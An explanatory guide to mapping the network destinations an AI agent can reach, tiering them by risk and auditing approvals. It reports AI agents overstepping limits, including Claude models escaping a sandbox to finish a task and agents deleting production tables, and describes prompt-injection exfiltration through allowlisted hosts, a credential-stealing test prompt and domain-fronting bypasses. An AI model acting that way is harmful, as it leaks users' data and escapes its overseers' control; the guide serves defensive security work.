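# Mapping what an AI agent can reach: listing network destinations, sorting them by risk, and auditing who approved the high-risk ones

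## What an agent's reach is and why it has to be mapped

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a program or sending a message. Many of these actions involve contacting another machine, and the agent's reach is everything it can contact. Mapping that reach means listing those machines, checking the list against what the agent can actually do, and finding out who approved the riskiest entries. Firewall administrators have reviewed lists of permitted connections for decades, but agents make the job harder because they choose their own steps, write new programs as they work, and often act through services that someone else runs.

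### How a request gets out

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model outputs a structured request, such as the name of a ticket-lookup tool and a ticket number. Software around the model runs the lookup and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model outputs no more tool requests. The model itself does not contact any host, so "the agent contacts a host" is shorthand for this whole loop.

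For most tools, requests leave from a machine belonging to whoever deployed the agent. Anthropic runs web search, web fetch and a couple of other tools on its own servers, so the deploying company's firewall log records a connection to Anthropic but not the page the model requested. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have no network access, but Codex can still take in text from the web because its search results come from an index that OpenAI maintains.

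A shell, the tool that runs typed commands, is the hardest case. One call can start a package installer, which starts further programs, and each of them may open network connections. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a control inside the agent's application can inspect the call but cannot monitor a subprocess once it is running. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to test them, therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process.

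Several barriers can stand between an agent and the outside. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent's code can touch. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent write in its project folder and keeps it offline. *Egress* is network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, such as a file upload to an outside host. A *proxy* is a server that outgoing requests must pass through and that can allow, block and log them. It usually works from an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations, and blocks everything else. In Codex, an allowlist of one host restricts traffic to that host only if the proxy is running. If network access is on and the proxy is off, commands can contact any destination.

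Some network requests come from a *tool server*, a program that offers tools to an agent, rather than from the agent itself. Tool servers often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting models to tools. The diagram in MCP's *Architecture* shows servers on the user's machine that open local files or a database, and a server on the internet that calls outside services.

### The units of the map

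This example uses an invented software company, with invented hosts and figures. The company has three agents: a coordinating agent that reads incoming work and hands it out, a coding agent that has a shell and fixes bugs, and a support agent that has tools for tickets and mail. The design document names 24 destinations for the three agents combined.

A *destination* is a host or service an agent can contact, recorded with its port, protocol and, where the controls allow it, method and path. One of the 24 invented destinations is packages.example.com on port 443 over HTTPS, limited to read requests under the path /python/. This detail matters because an attacker can use an allowed host to steal data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which hidden instructions in a planted file led the desktop agent Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's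 Anthropic account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service address, which the product needs to work. The proxy checked the host name, found it on the allowlist and let the files through.

A *grant* is a permission that lets one agent contact one destination. If all three invented agents may use the package host, there are three grants. The *approver* is the person, rule or model whose decision created the grant. Codex can have all three kinds of approver. A user may answer a request for access, a line of configuration may allow a domain in advance, or a setting may send the request to a second agent for review.

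Destinations that share the same approval and review rules form a *risk tier*. The invented company might put read-only manuals in one tier and anything that can carry customer data to strangers in another. A *high-risk grant* is a grant to a destination in the highest permitted tier, such as the support agent's permission to use the outgoing mail gateway. The definition says "permitted" because some destinations will be too dangerous to put on any agent's allowlist.

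An *intermediary* is a permitted service that can contact other destinations. An agent's *indirect reach* is the set of destinations it can cause another service or agent to contact. Suppose the invented company's mail tool server fetches a preview of every public link in a message. The tool server is then an intermediary, and every public web site is within the support agent's indirect reach. GitLab likewise says in a guide to its own agent sandbox that an agent that takes over a service on the allowlist gains that service's network access.

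### Four kinds of reach

"What can this agent contact?" has four different answers. *Intended reach* is the destinations the designers meant the agent to contact. *Granted reach* is the destinations that the configuration permits. *Observed reach* is the destinations that appear in logs over a stated period. *Actual reach* is everything the agent could contact, directly or indirectly, whether or not it ever has. Four hosts from the invented company, one for each kind, come out differently:

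| Invented host | Intended | Granted | Observed (30 days) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wiki.internal, a company wiki in the design document that nobody put on the allowlist | yes | no | no | no |
| uploads.example.net, a file-sharing host that the rule "*.example.net" happens to admit | no | yes | no | yes |
| stats.example.net, a usage counter that a package installer calls, admitted by the same rule | no | yes | yes | yes |
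| blog.example.org, a stranger's site that the mail tool server will preview | no | no | no | yes |

The agent's inability to reach the wiki is only a nuisance. When a task fails because of it, somebody complains and an administrator adds the host, but nobody complains about the other three.

An agent's configuration file can understate what the agent can reach. GitLab's sandbox always allows four destinations, including the local machine and the GitLab instance itself, even if the project's own list omits them. More seriously, if a job lacks the privileges to create the sandbox, by default it runs anyway, with a warning in its log but no network rules. A reviewer who read only the configuration file could then record a short allowlist for an agent running without a sandbox. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, though GitLab says projects with custom images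 can still bypass the check.

Logging an agent's connections is a sensible way to draft an allowlist, and products now support it, but a log is only a sample of what the agent can reach. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, describes a policy for agents hosted by Microsoft that has an audit mode, which observes outgoing calls, and an enforced mode, which blocks them. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, calculates the chance of observing a connection that is live in only one phase of a cycle of T phases. If an observer watches w consecutive phases from a random starting point, the chance is w/T, up to a maximum of 1. By that rule, a 30-day log has a one in three chance of recording a licence check that the invented coding agent makes once every 90 days.

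An agent may not make contact on a regular cycle. If the moment of contact is chosen after the watching ends, Takashita's formula no longer applies, and watching gives no protection unless it covers the whole period. The study is small and has one author, so its count of tools is only suggestive, but it found that just 30% of one coding agent's tools were visible at the start of a session.

The widest gap is between intended and actual reach. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between an agent's mandate, which is what its instructions and the organisation's policies authorise, and its effective authority, which is what its tools, credentials, network access and controls together let it cause. In the paper's example, three developers had switched off per-command approvals on machines that held credentials for production databases,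 and two of the agents deleted production tables. The organisation did not treat the deletions as incidents because they fitted the task and both tables were scratch tables that the developers had just made. Nothing in the set-up would have stopped the same command against a table that mattered. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work at a security company and keep the underlying records confidential, so the case illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

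### Why limit reach when someone already supervises behaviour

Anthropic groups the causes of harmful agent actions into three categories. A user may be careless or malicious. The model may take a step nobody asked for, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Or an outsider may attack, often through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent reads. A block on an unlisted host works the same way in all three cases because it doesn't depend on why the request was made.

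Supervision depends on the agent's reason for acting and on somebody's attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked users to approve each write, command and network request. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. A classifier can now replace many of those approvals, but it misses about 17% of overreaching actions.

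In February 2026, as an exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly request to run a prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions for Claude Code to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Twenty-five runs of one prompt are a poor guide to how often such tricks succeed in general, but the mechanism is fairly clear. The instruction came from the user and looked like work, so a classifier that judges actions by the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have prevented this, either by blocking the outside address or by keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

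*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing limits in the network, outside the agent, because hostile text can manipulate an agent and so it cannot reliably block its own leaks. Every agent would start with no reach until a policy grants it some. NVIDIA's red team came to a similar conclusion from experience of attacks, and lists egress control among its three mandatory measures.

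Tran and colleagues state most of the limits of this case. Control over destinations can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved host, but not from sending too much data to an approved one. It also doesn't show what an outside service does with the data it receives. Network routes are only part of what a mistake can affect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also counts credentials, file permissions, delegated tokens and services that will act for the agent. A map of reach therefore shows the limits of where harm can spread, but not how much harm is possible within them.

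### What the limits cost

According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), tighter containment reduces both the damage an agent can do and the work it can do. Anthropic's chat product runs code in a throwaway container, where the code can do little harm but also cannot open the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one self-reported account of a year of agent deployments, in which narrow permissions left agents deciding from partial information and broad ones let small mistakes do large damage. The remedy it suggests, designing read and write access separately, is sound for files and databases. The split is less clean over a network, because a request to read a page can carry data out in the address.

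Limits also give an agent back some freedom. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with the network off by default, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work inside the sandbox without asking. However, the virtual machine around Claude Cowork also shut out customers' own security monitoring.

The lists also need upkeep. NVIDIA finds it difficult to define lists that suit every use, and recommends tiers of rules, with case-by-case approval for anything they don't cover. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists can give agents access beyond their intended privileges. Lists go out of date because a remote tool server can change its behaviour after approval, and because agents start sub-agents and pick up new tools while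 they run.

### The procedure, and where it comes from

The work falls into five steps.

1. List every destination that each agent's configuration permits.
2. Trace what the permitted services, and the other agents, can contact in turn.
3. Test the list from inside the agent's environment, trying hosts that should fail as well as hosts that should answer.
4. Sort the destinations into risk tiers.
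5. Audit the approvals: count the high-risk grants and find the approver behind each one.

The order matters mostly at the end, because the reviewer can't count high-risk grants before deciding which destinations are high-risk. The reviewer will often have to return to the list after testing. At the start, the invented company knows its 24 intended destinations but not its granted, observed or actual reach.

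No published standard combines these five steps for AI agents. The steps come from separate sources, and the audit borrows heavily from firewall reviews. Controls on an agent's reach are fairly common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 16 production systems that let people set which tools, files, networks or environments an agent can access. The six agencies recommend many of the pieces, including a registry checked against the agents actually running, an approved list of tools, human approval for actions such as network egress, recorded chains of grants, and regular audits of privilege changes. However, the agencies do not combine these pieces into one procedure, and they call the relevant standards immature.

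The US standards agency NIST plans sets of security controls for single agents and for multi-agent systems. By late October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline, and the outline covers predictive AI. Agent Baseline, which Salomon and colleagues summarise, comes closest to a combined framework. It has controls for mapping an agent's effective access, independent approval and checking outcomes, but version 1.0 is still a draft.

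## Listing every destination an agent is permitted to contact

To list the destinations an agent is permitted to contact, a reviewer reads the configuration settings that grant access. These settings are in many places besides the allowlist file. The reviewer decides what the list will cover, reads every source of permission, writes one record for each grant, and then merges records that describe the same destination.

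### One agent, one identity, one environment

Each list should cover one agent, under one identity, in one environment, because changing any of these can alter what the agent is permitted to contact.

What an agent can reach depends as much on its mode as on which product it is. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents in 13 configurations on 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file. With full access, Codex could produce all 599. In its approval modes it could still produce 597, but a person or a second model had to approve nearly half of them. The paper therefore measures each configuration separately. Network destinations also need to be listed separately for each configuration. For example, Anthropic says that one permission mode in Claude Code lets shell commands contact hosts outside the allowlist unless a further setting locks it.

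An agent's identity is the account whose credentials its requests carry. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* says its agents run under the identity of whoever starts them, so their access may differ from user to user. For agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a separate account for every agent and every class of tool server. If several agents share one account, a reviewer can't tell which of them a permission was meant for.

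The environment is where the agent's code runs. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, lets users move a sandbox from their own machine to Docker's cloud, but the network rules they added locally do not move with it. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists a sandbox for one way of running its agents and unrestricted network access for another.

The invented company needs three lists, one for each agent, because each agent runs in only one mode, under its own account, in the company's cloud. If a developer also ran the coding agent on a laptop, the company would need a fourth list.

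### Sandbox, proxy and firewall rules

The sandbox policy is the natural place to start, because it lists the hosts, and sometimes the ports, that the agent's shell commands may contact. It omits whatever runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers shell commands and the processes they start, but its allowlist does not limit the web-fetch tool, local tool servers or hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments). Users can also exempt particular shell commands from the sandbox, and those commands then have no network restrictions. A rule that lets the fetch tool read pages from a domain also adds that domain to the shell's allowlist.

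One policy may draw on several files, because Claude Code merges the domain lists from administrators, users and projects unless an administrator locks them. A developer who answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" adds a lasting entry. In automatic mode, Claude can also request extra hosts for a single command, subject to a classifier's approval. That approval ends with the command and never appears in a settings file, so a reviewer can at best record one open-ended entry that covers any host no rule denies and lists the classifier as approver.

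Centrally set rules may also fail to reach the agent. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes rules that administrators set in the cloud for every copy of Codex in a company. If Codex has no valid saved copy of these rules and cannot fetch them, it runs without them. Checking the combined settings on the machine where the agent runs is therefore safer than checking the policy in the administrator's console. Claude Code has a panel that displays its combined settings.

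Proxy and firewall rules cover all the traffic that passes through them, whichever tool sent it, so they can fill gaps in the sandbox policy. However, they often don't specify which agent or program they apply to. NVIDIA (2026) describes a more precise design in OpenShell, its agent sandbox, where a rule applies only if the host, port and calling program all match. Podala Narasimha points out that outside services go by name and their addresses change, so a firewall rule written as a numeric address may no longer lead to the intended service.

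### Defaults that nobody typed in

Some permissions come with the product. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* names all four of the destinations that the sandbox always allows:

- localhost, the machine the job runs on;
- host.docker.internal, the name a container uses for the machine that hosts it;
- the customer's own GitLab instance;
- the GitLab Duo Workflow Service, which belongs to the agent platform.

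GitLab's security page says these agents have network access only to the GitLab instance by default, so a reviewer who relied on that page alone would miss three destinations.

The customer's own rules come on top. The owner of a top-level group, or the administrator of a self-managed instance, sets a baseline for every project underneath, and a project can add a configuration file. How the two combine depends on whether the baseline is in flexible or strict mode:

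| Setting in the project's file | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed domains | added to the baseline | no effect |
| Blocked domains | added to the baseline | added to the baseline |
| GitLab's recommended domains | project's choice replaces the baseline's | project can only switch them off |
| All local sockets | project's choice replaces the baseline's | project can only switch them off |

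The same line in a project's file can therefore grant access in one group and have no effect in another. GitLab also reads the file only from a project's default branch, so a reviewer should ignore versions on other branches.

The recommended domains are off by default. One line switches them on and adds about 170 entries. Most are package registries and developer sites, but the list also includes GitHub's text-sharing site and a wildcard for Amazon's S3 storage, where anyone can rent space. GitLab warns that data could leave through these domains.

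Docker's sandboxes work similarly. According to Docker's *Network policies*, a kit (a packaged set-up for an agent) can include read-only network rules that apply automatically. Destinations allowed by these rules stay open even if the account's default is to deny everything, so a reviewer who sees "deny-all" still has to read the kit.

### Tools, tool servers and connectors

A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, description and accepted inputs. A reviewer can learn from it what the agent may ask for, but often not where the request will go. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a test of how agents handle private data, has a mail tool that fixes the sender on the server but lets the agent fill in the recipient on each call. A list of hosts would contain one mail server, while the agent could write to any address the tool accepts. The record for such a tool needs a note of who can receive data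 through it.

Tool definitions can also change after approval. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol gives the client no built-in way to detect these changes and doesn't require a log of tool calls. A reviewer should keep a dated copy of each definition to compare with later ones.

Configuration files show which tool servers an agent uses, even when the agent isn't running, but they are easy to miss. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates a detector that reads the configuration files in a user's profile. Many agents also read configuration files inside individual projects, and the detector misses any server declared there. A search for tool servers therefore has to include code repositories. For a remote server, the file gives a web address, which goes into the inventory. For a local server, it gives only the command that starts the program, and the program's own connections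 count as indirect reach.

An approved list of tool servers helps if it identifies each server by more than its name, because a different program could otherwise run under an approved name. When an administrator supplies a list, Codex enables a server only if both its name and its command or web address match.

A connector is a ready-made link to an account on an outside service, such as a mailbox or a file store. Its settings show the service and the permissions attached to the credential, which determine what the agent may do there. They don't show which other services the same credential works on. The reviewer also has to look for credentials that nobody meant to give the agent. For example, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk by default, including credential files, and Anthropic provides no built-in list of files to protect.

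### What one agent's tool list missed

Takashita's figure of 30% for the tools visible at the start of a session comes from a coding agent's inventory of its own tools. The agent, which was used in preparing the paper, listed 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start and 100 appeared after it used a search function that loads more definitions. It also sorted the tools into ten classes of effect, from writing a file to contacting a person.

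The missing 100 tools added no new class of effect. The 43 visible ones already covered all ten, partly because they included a shell. Takashita then took each class in turn, removed every named tool with that effect except the shell, and checked whether the agent could still produce it. For five of the ten it could:

- writing files;
- starting processes;
- contacting the network;
- changing the code repository;
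- reading secrets from the environment.

The agent lost the other five, which were changing outside services, publishing, messaging people, starting other agents and scheduling later actions. According to Takashita, these need credentials the shell did not have. For a network inventory, this means deleting a web tool from the list may not remove any destinations. The shell's network rules and the credentials it can use matter more.

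This evidence is thin because it comes from one session in one environment, and the agent classified the tools itself from their descriptions. The agent also could not see the permission mode, which blocks some individual calls. Takashita calls the result a reading rather than an audit.

The larger comparison by Chen and colleagues supports the point about the shell. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a planning mode that restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but keeps the shell. In this mode, the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary mode. The planning mode of Google's Gemini CLI removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76. In Takashita's session, by contrast, removing the shell eliminated only one of the agent's ten classes of effect, because named tools covered the other nine.

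### Requests from a provider's servers

Browser and search tools that run on a provider's servers need their own entries. The agent's settings show whether such a tool is on, and sometimes whether it fetches live pages, but not which pages it will fetch. When the user gives Codex full access, its search switches by default from OpenAI's stored index to live results, though an administrator can prevent this by permitting only the stored index. The inventory should list the provider's search service as one destination and include whether the pages behind it are live.

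### Mirrors, metadata services, sockets and set-up scripts

A package mirror is a company's own copy of a public software registry. The package installer's settings give the mirror's name, but not where the mirror looks for a package it lacks. The settings also don't always show every host an installation needs. For example, GitLab's recommended list has separate entries for the Python package index and the host that stores the files.

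Cloud metadata services rarely appear on allowlists. They are reached at a fixed local address, usually 169.254.169.254, and provide a cloud machine with information about itself, sometimes including credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses a permitted hostname if it resolves only to this kind of address. The check applies only to hostnames, so if a command uses the numeric address, access depends on the ordinary allowlist and permission mode. The proxy also skips the check when it passes traffic to a company proxy. The inventory should have an explicit entry for the metadata address, even if every route to it is blocked.

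Products also differ in how they treat private company addresses. Suppose wiki.internal is on the allowlist and resolves to an address beginning with 10, a range reserved for private networks. Claude Code will connect, but OpenAI explains that Codex will refuse by default, even though the name is on the list.

A local socket is a file-like channel between programs on one machine. Its traffic doesn't cross the network, so it won't appear in a firewall log. The sandbox settings show which sockets the agent may use, or that it may use all of them, but not what the program at the other end can do. For example, Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket effectively gives access to the host machine.

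Set-up scripts install what an agent needs before it starts. Reading a script reveals the hosts it names, but not the hosts that its installers contact. In GitLab, these scripts run outside the sandbox, so none of the domain rules above apply to them. They also have access to the tokens of the person who started the agent, so anyone who can change the configuration file can affect what runs with a colleague's credentials. GitLab advises customers to require named owners to approve changes to the file.

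OpenAI's cloud version of Codex also gives set-up scripts access to the network and to secrets. It removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default. For both products, the inventory should include the destinations that set-up scripts can reach and say when they are open. An agent that can propose changes to its own repository may also be able to propose a new set-up script.

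### The inventory record

Each grant gets one record. This one is for uploads.example.net, the invented file-sharing host that a wildcard happens to admit:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and mode | coding agent, unattended |
| Identity | its own service account |
| Environment | build jobs in the company's cloud |
| Destination | uploads.example.net |
| Port and protocol | any port, through the sandbox's proxy |
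| Methods and paths | all |
| Source of permission | project's sandbox file |
| Exact rule | *.example.net |
| Calling program | any shell command |
| When open | while the agent runs |
| Credentials within reach | token for the package registry |
| Other names or addresses | none found |
| Can contact further hosts | unknown |
| In the design document | no |
| Approver | unknown |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 |

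Copying the exact rule lets others check the reviewer's interpretation. Here the rule gives no port, which in Claude Code means every port on the host. The date matters because destinations disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested tool servers that anyone could find on the internet, and 41.6% of those it confirmed were gone when it measured again about 72 hours later. A company's own servers should last longer, but an old entry may still point to a name that somebody else now controls.

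Unknown fields should say "unknown" rather than stay blank, so that nobody mistakes missing information for a finding. Takashita applied a stricter rule to a map of what each part of a trading program may do. The check would not run if the code used a destination that the map omitted. The map also showed that one function bought shares in a practice account without waiting for approval, although the documentation said the AI never did so.

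### Merging the entries

To merge the allowlists, a reviewer first needs to know which route each request takes. Claude Code can check a shell command's destination against its own allowlist and then pass the connection to a company proxy. Both must allow the request, so the agent is permitted to contact only the hosts on both lists. If the fetch tool uses a separate route, the agent is permitted to contact any host that either route allows. If the company instead replaces Claude Code's built-in proxy with its own, Claude Code's allowlist has no effect on the traffic sent there, and the reviewer should leave it out for that traffic.

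The same wildcard symbol means different things in different products. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, and a double asterisk covers both. In Claude Code, a wildcard at the start of a name works for shell commands, but a wildcard elsewhere in a fetch rule works only for fetches. The reviewer should keep each wildcard in the inventory, list the known hosts under it, and mark it as open-ended. In Codex and Docker, deny rules override allow rules, so the reviewer should remove any host that a deny rule covers from the list.

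A redirect is a reply that sends the client to another address, but it doesn't grant permission to contact that address. When a shell command follows a redirect to a new host, the proxy checks that host like any other, so the new host needs its own record if a rule permits it. If a provider's fetch tool follows the redirect, the request doesn't pass through the company's proxy.

Many unrelated services can share one IP address or one company's network. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) measured how concentrated remote tool servers are by adding up the squares of each network's share of them. The total was 0.736. This total always falls between the largest share squared and the largest share itself, so one network must host between 74% and 86% of the servers the study could reach. A firewall rule that allowed that network's whole address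 range would let an agent contact most of them.

Rules based on names are better than rules based on addresses, but a program can get around them through domain fronting, which Docker and Anthropic both warn about. The program gives the proxy a permitted name, then uses the encrypted connection to contact a different service behind the same provider. Services that share an address should have separate records, each listing the shared address.

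Two names for a host belong in one record if they lead to the same service with the same access. The record must keep both names because most rules match names, so blocking one leaves the other open. Numeric addresses count as names here, and the way they are written can make a rule ambiguous. In Claude Code, it can be unclear where an IPv6 address without brackets ends and the port begins. Claude Code then interprets allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly.

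**Rules limited to certain methods or paths.** The invented company's proxy lets agents read from packages.example.com only under /python/, but the sandbox's allowlist contains just the host name. Shell requests pass through both, so the narrower rule applies. If an agent also had a fetch tool that bypassed the proxy, the agent could reach every path on the host, and the record should list the whole host. Even a narrow rule may not restrict what a request contains. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, where the basic permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program run but cannot stop it from choosing zero.

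### From 58 entries to 41 destinations

The invented company's three lists contain 58 entries. Fifteen repeat a destination in another list or file, which leaves 43. Two more are second names for hosts on the list, which leaves 41. Replacing *.example.net with the two known hosts it allows brings the count to 42. A deny rule cancels one, leaving 41 granted destinations.

The design document named 24. All of them are now on the list, since an administrator added wiki.internal after a task failed. The other 17 came from these sources:

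| Source | Unintended destinations |
|---|---|
| Product defaults that the company cannot remove | 3 |
| Recommended package hosts, switched on as a set | 6 |
| The wildcard *.example.net | 2 |
| Tool servers and connectors | 3 |
| A set-up script | 2 |
| A local socket | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** |

Only the two wildcard hosts come from a rule that somebody wrote too broadly. Most of the others came with something else, such as a product, a recommended list or a tool. The count of 41 is a minimum, because *.example.net may allow hosts that the reviewer doesn't know about. The count includes the mail tool server but not the public sites whose links that server previews, since no rule grants the support agent access to them.

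## Tracing what permitted services can reach in turn

The invented company's agents may contact 41 destinations directly. Several of these are services that send their own requests, as the mail tool server does when it previews a link, and an agent can influence where those requests go. Even a carefully compiled list of direct destinations omits the hosts that receive these requests.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that people usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it, and rarely ask what the listed service can itself contact. GitLab says the same gap exists wherever code runs behind an allowlist, including build machines, hosted sandboxes and tool servers.

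### Drawing the graph

A reviewer can trace these onward connections with a graph, in which arrows (edges) join points (nodes) that represent agents, tools, services and hosts. An edge from B to C means that any caller of B can make it send a request to C. An agent's grants are edges too, so a chain of edges shows how the agent could affect a host it has no permission to contact.

Some edges exist by design. A tool that fetches web pages for its caller has a design edge to every site it will fetch from. Other edges exist only if a service fails or somebody takes it over. A package mirror should contact only a few public registries, but if its machine can connect to the whole internet, only the mirror's software stops a caller from using that connection. The mirror therefore has design edges to the registries and failure edges to everything else.

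The reviewer finds design edges by reading a service's documentation and settings, and failure edges by reading the firewall rules around the service. The reviewer doesn't need to know what flaw might one day open a route to identify it as a failure edge.

The graph takes five steps to build:

1. Make a node for every agent and every destination in the inventory.
2. Draw a design edge from each agent to each destination it has a grant for, and to each agent it can hand work to.
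3. For each service, draw a design edge to everything it contacts on a caller's behalf.
4. For each service the company runs, draw a failure edge to anything else that the network rules let it contact.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every new service that turns up.

A service with no limits on its outgoing traffic gets one failure edge, to a node called "any public host". This node stands for the whole internet and has no outgoing edges. Step 4 covers only the company's own services because the company can't restrict what an outside host contacts. If an outside host looks too risky, the company's remedy is to remove the grant.

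A breadth-first search then finds everything that an agent can reach. It starts at the agent, visits every node one edge away, then every node two edges away, and so on:

```
search(start, kinds):
    seen = {start}
    came_from = {}
    queue = [start]
    while queue is not empty:
        node = take the first item from queue
        for each edge from node to next:
            if edge.kind is in kinds and next is not in seen:
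                add next to seen
                came_from[next] = node
                add next to the end of queue
    return seen, came_from

by_design  = search(agent, {design})
if_failure = search(agent, {design, failure})
```

Each node joins the queue at most once, so two services that call each other can't make the search loop forever. The `came_from` record lets the reviewer trace an unexpected host back to the grant that leads to it.

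### Two results for the invented company

The first design search for the support agent returned "any public host", because the mail tool server would preview any public link. The company then added a firewall rule that lets the tool server fetch from only six sites, none of them among the 41 granted destinations. Because the rule is enforced outside the tool server, it still applies if someone takes over the server.

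The coordinating agent makes a good worked case because it has grants for only eight destinations but can hand work to the other two agents. This is its design search, counting hosts and services but not agents:

| Edges from the start | What the search adds | Destinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | its own eight destinations, the coding agent and the support agent | 8 |
| 2 | the other 33 granted destinations | 41 |
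| 3 | the six sites that the mail tool server previews | 47 |

The company's package mirror, packages.example.com, adds nothing to this total because the public registries it draws on are among the recommended package hosts the company has already allowed. The total also leaves out mail delivery. The outgoing gateway passes messages to mail servers everywhere, but the agent picks an address rather than a host, so the reviewer records separately who can receive mail.

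With failure edges included, the number of reachable destinations is unbounded because the mirror's machine can connect to any public host. The path runs from the coordinating agent to the coding agent, then to the mirror, and then to the whole internet. The reviewer records "47 by design; unbounded if packages.example.com is compromised", because 47 alone would hide the mirror's open connection and "unbounded" alone would hide the six preview sites. The risk tiers should address how strictly to treat such a mirror.

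### Delegation and combined permissions

The coordinating agent can reach 39 of its 47 destinations only by delegating. It can't open a shell, but it can ask the coding agent to run a command, and the resulting network request uses the coding agent's grants. A reviewer who examined each agent separately would describe the coordinating agent as the most restricted of the three.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), Parisel argues that least privilege, the rule that each account should have only the permissions its task needs, is not enough for agents because their permissions combine. The paper sets out a model for finding these combinations. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. For a shared resource, the model draws an arrow from the agent that writes to the agent that reads. Direct communication counts in both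 directions, because a reply or a returned file can influence the agent that delegated the task.

An agent's *effective autonomy* is everything it may do itself plus everything that the agents along its arrows may do. Parisel looks for three harmful combinations:

- An agent that can approve access also influences the agent that will use the access.
- An agent that wants access influences the agent that decides whether to approve it.
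- A chain of influence joins two areas that company policy says must stay separate, such as production systems and financial controls.

The invented company has a combination of the last kind. The support agent reads customers' tickets and can add notes to them. The coding agent reads ticket notes and can upload to a file-sharing host, uploads.example.net. The support agent can't use that host and the coding agent has no access to customers' mail, so each set of permissions looks acceptable alone. Together they let customer data reach the host. The reviewer should draw a failure edge from the support agent to the coding agent, because the company never meant ticket notes to carry instructions.

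Parisel doesn't turn every meeting into an arrow. The model arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments, and measures the distance between two actions *a* and *b* as

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Each extra level the resources share divides the distance by four, before multiplying by F. A shared resource produces an arrow only if the greatest distance between anything one agent writes and anything the other reads reaches a threshold the company chooses.

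Parisel works through an invented company with ten agents. Its finance and engineering resources share a branch at depth 1 and have a multiplier of 1.75, so the distance between them is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, which Parisel uses as the threshold. One agent breaks the rules without influencing any other agent. It can write audit evidence and read legal records, which are 0.875 apart, and the limit for a single agent is 0.5. Another agent decides on releases and passes its decisions to the agent that asked for them, but the distance is only 0.014, so the model has no arrow between the two agents.

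A threshold like this helps a company decide which combinations to review first. It is less suited to a reach map, because a host is just as reachable when the two agents work in the same department. Setting the threshold to zero keeps every meeting in the graph. The model is also deliberately pessimistic, and Parisel has not tried it on a real system. An arrow shows that one agent could influence another, not that it has or that the second agent would comply.

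Some agents can start copies of themselves. A copy with the same grants adds no destinations, so one node in the graph can represent all the copies, but it doesn't show how many there may be. Takashita treats this as a branching process. If each agent tries to start b others and each attempt has probability p of approval, the population is certain to die out only when b × p is at most 1. In simulations with eight attempts per agent and approval for about 14% of them, 21% of runs grew to 100,000 agents, even though the system had refused most requests. A cap on the total number of agents limits growth at any approval rate. The calculation assumes that approvals are independent, which would be wrong for a system whose past refusals affect its later decisions.

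### Searching for paths or searching for names

Takashita also tested whether following paths catches more than checking names, using the trading program from the previous section. That program has an AI component that must never place an order. An existing check searched the component's source code for forbidden names. Takashita built a second check that maps which functions call which others, then searches for any path from the AI component to a dangerous function. The method is the same as for a network, except that the nodes are functions instead of hosts.

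Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the program. The path search caught all eight and the list of forbidden names caught two. Both checks passed the program with no hole in it. The list missed these six:

- a direct call to the function that places orders;
- a call to it under another name;
- a call through a helper function;
- a direct change to the practice account's ledger;
- an outside web address opened by an existing function;
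- a command started one module away.

The list missed even the direct call because it was out of date. It banned a function name that appeared nowhere in the program and omitted the functions that placed and sold orders, which appeared four and eleven times. A blocklist of hosts can also go out of date when a service moves to a new name.

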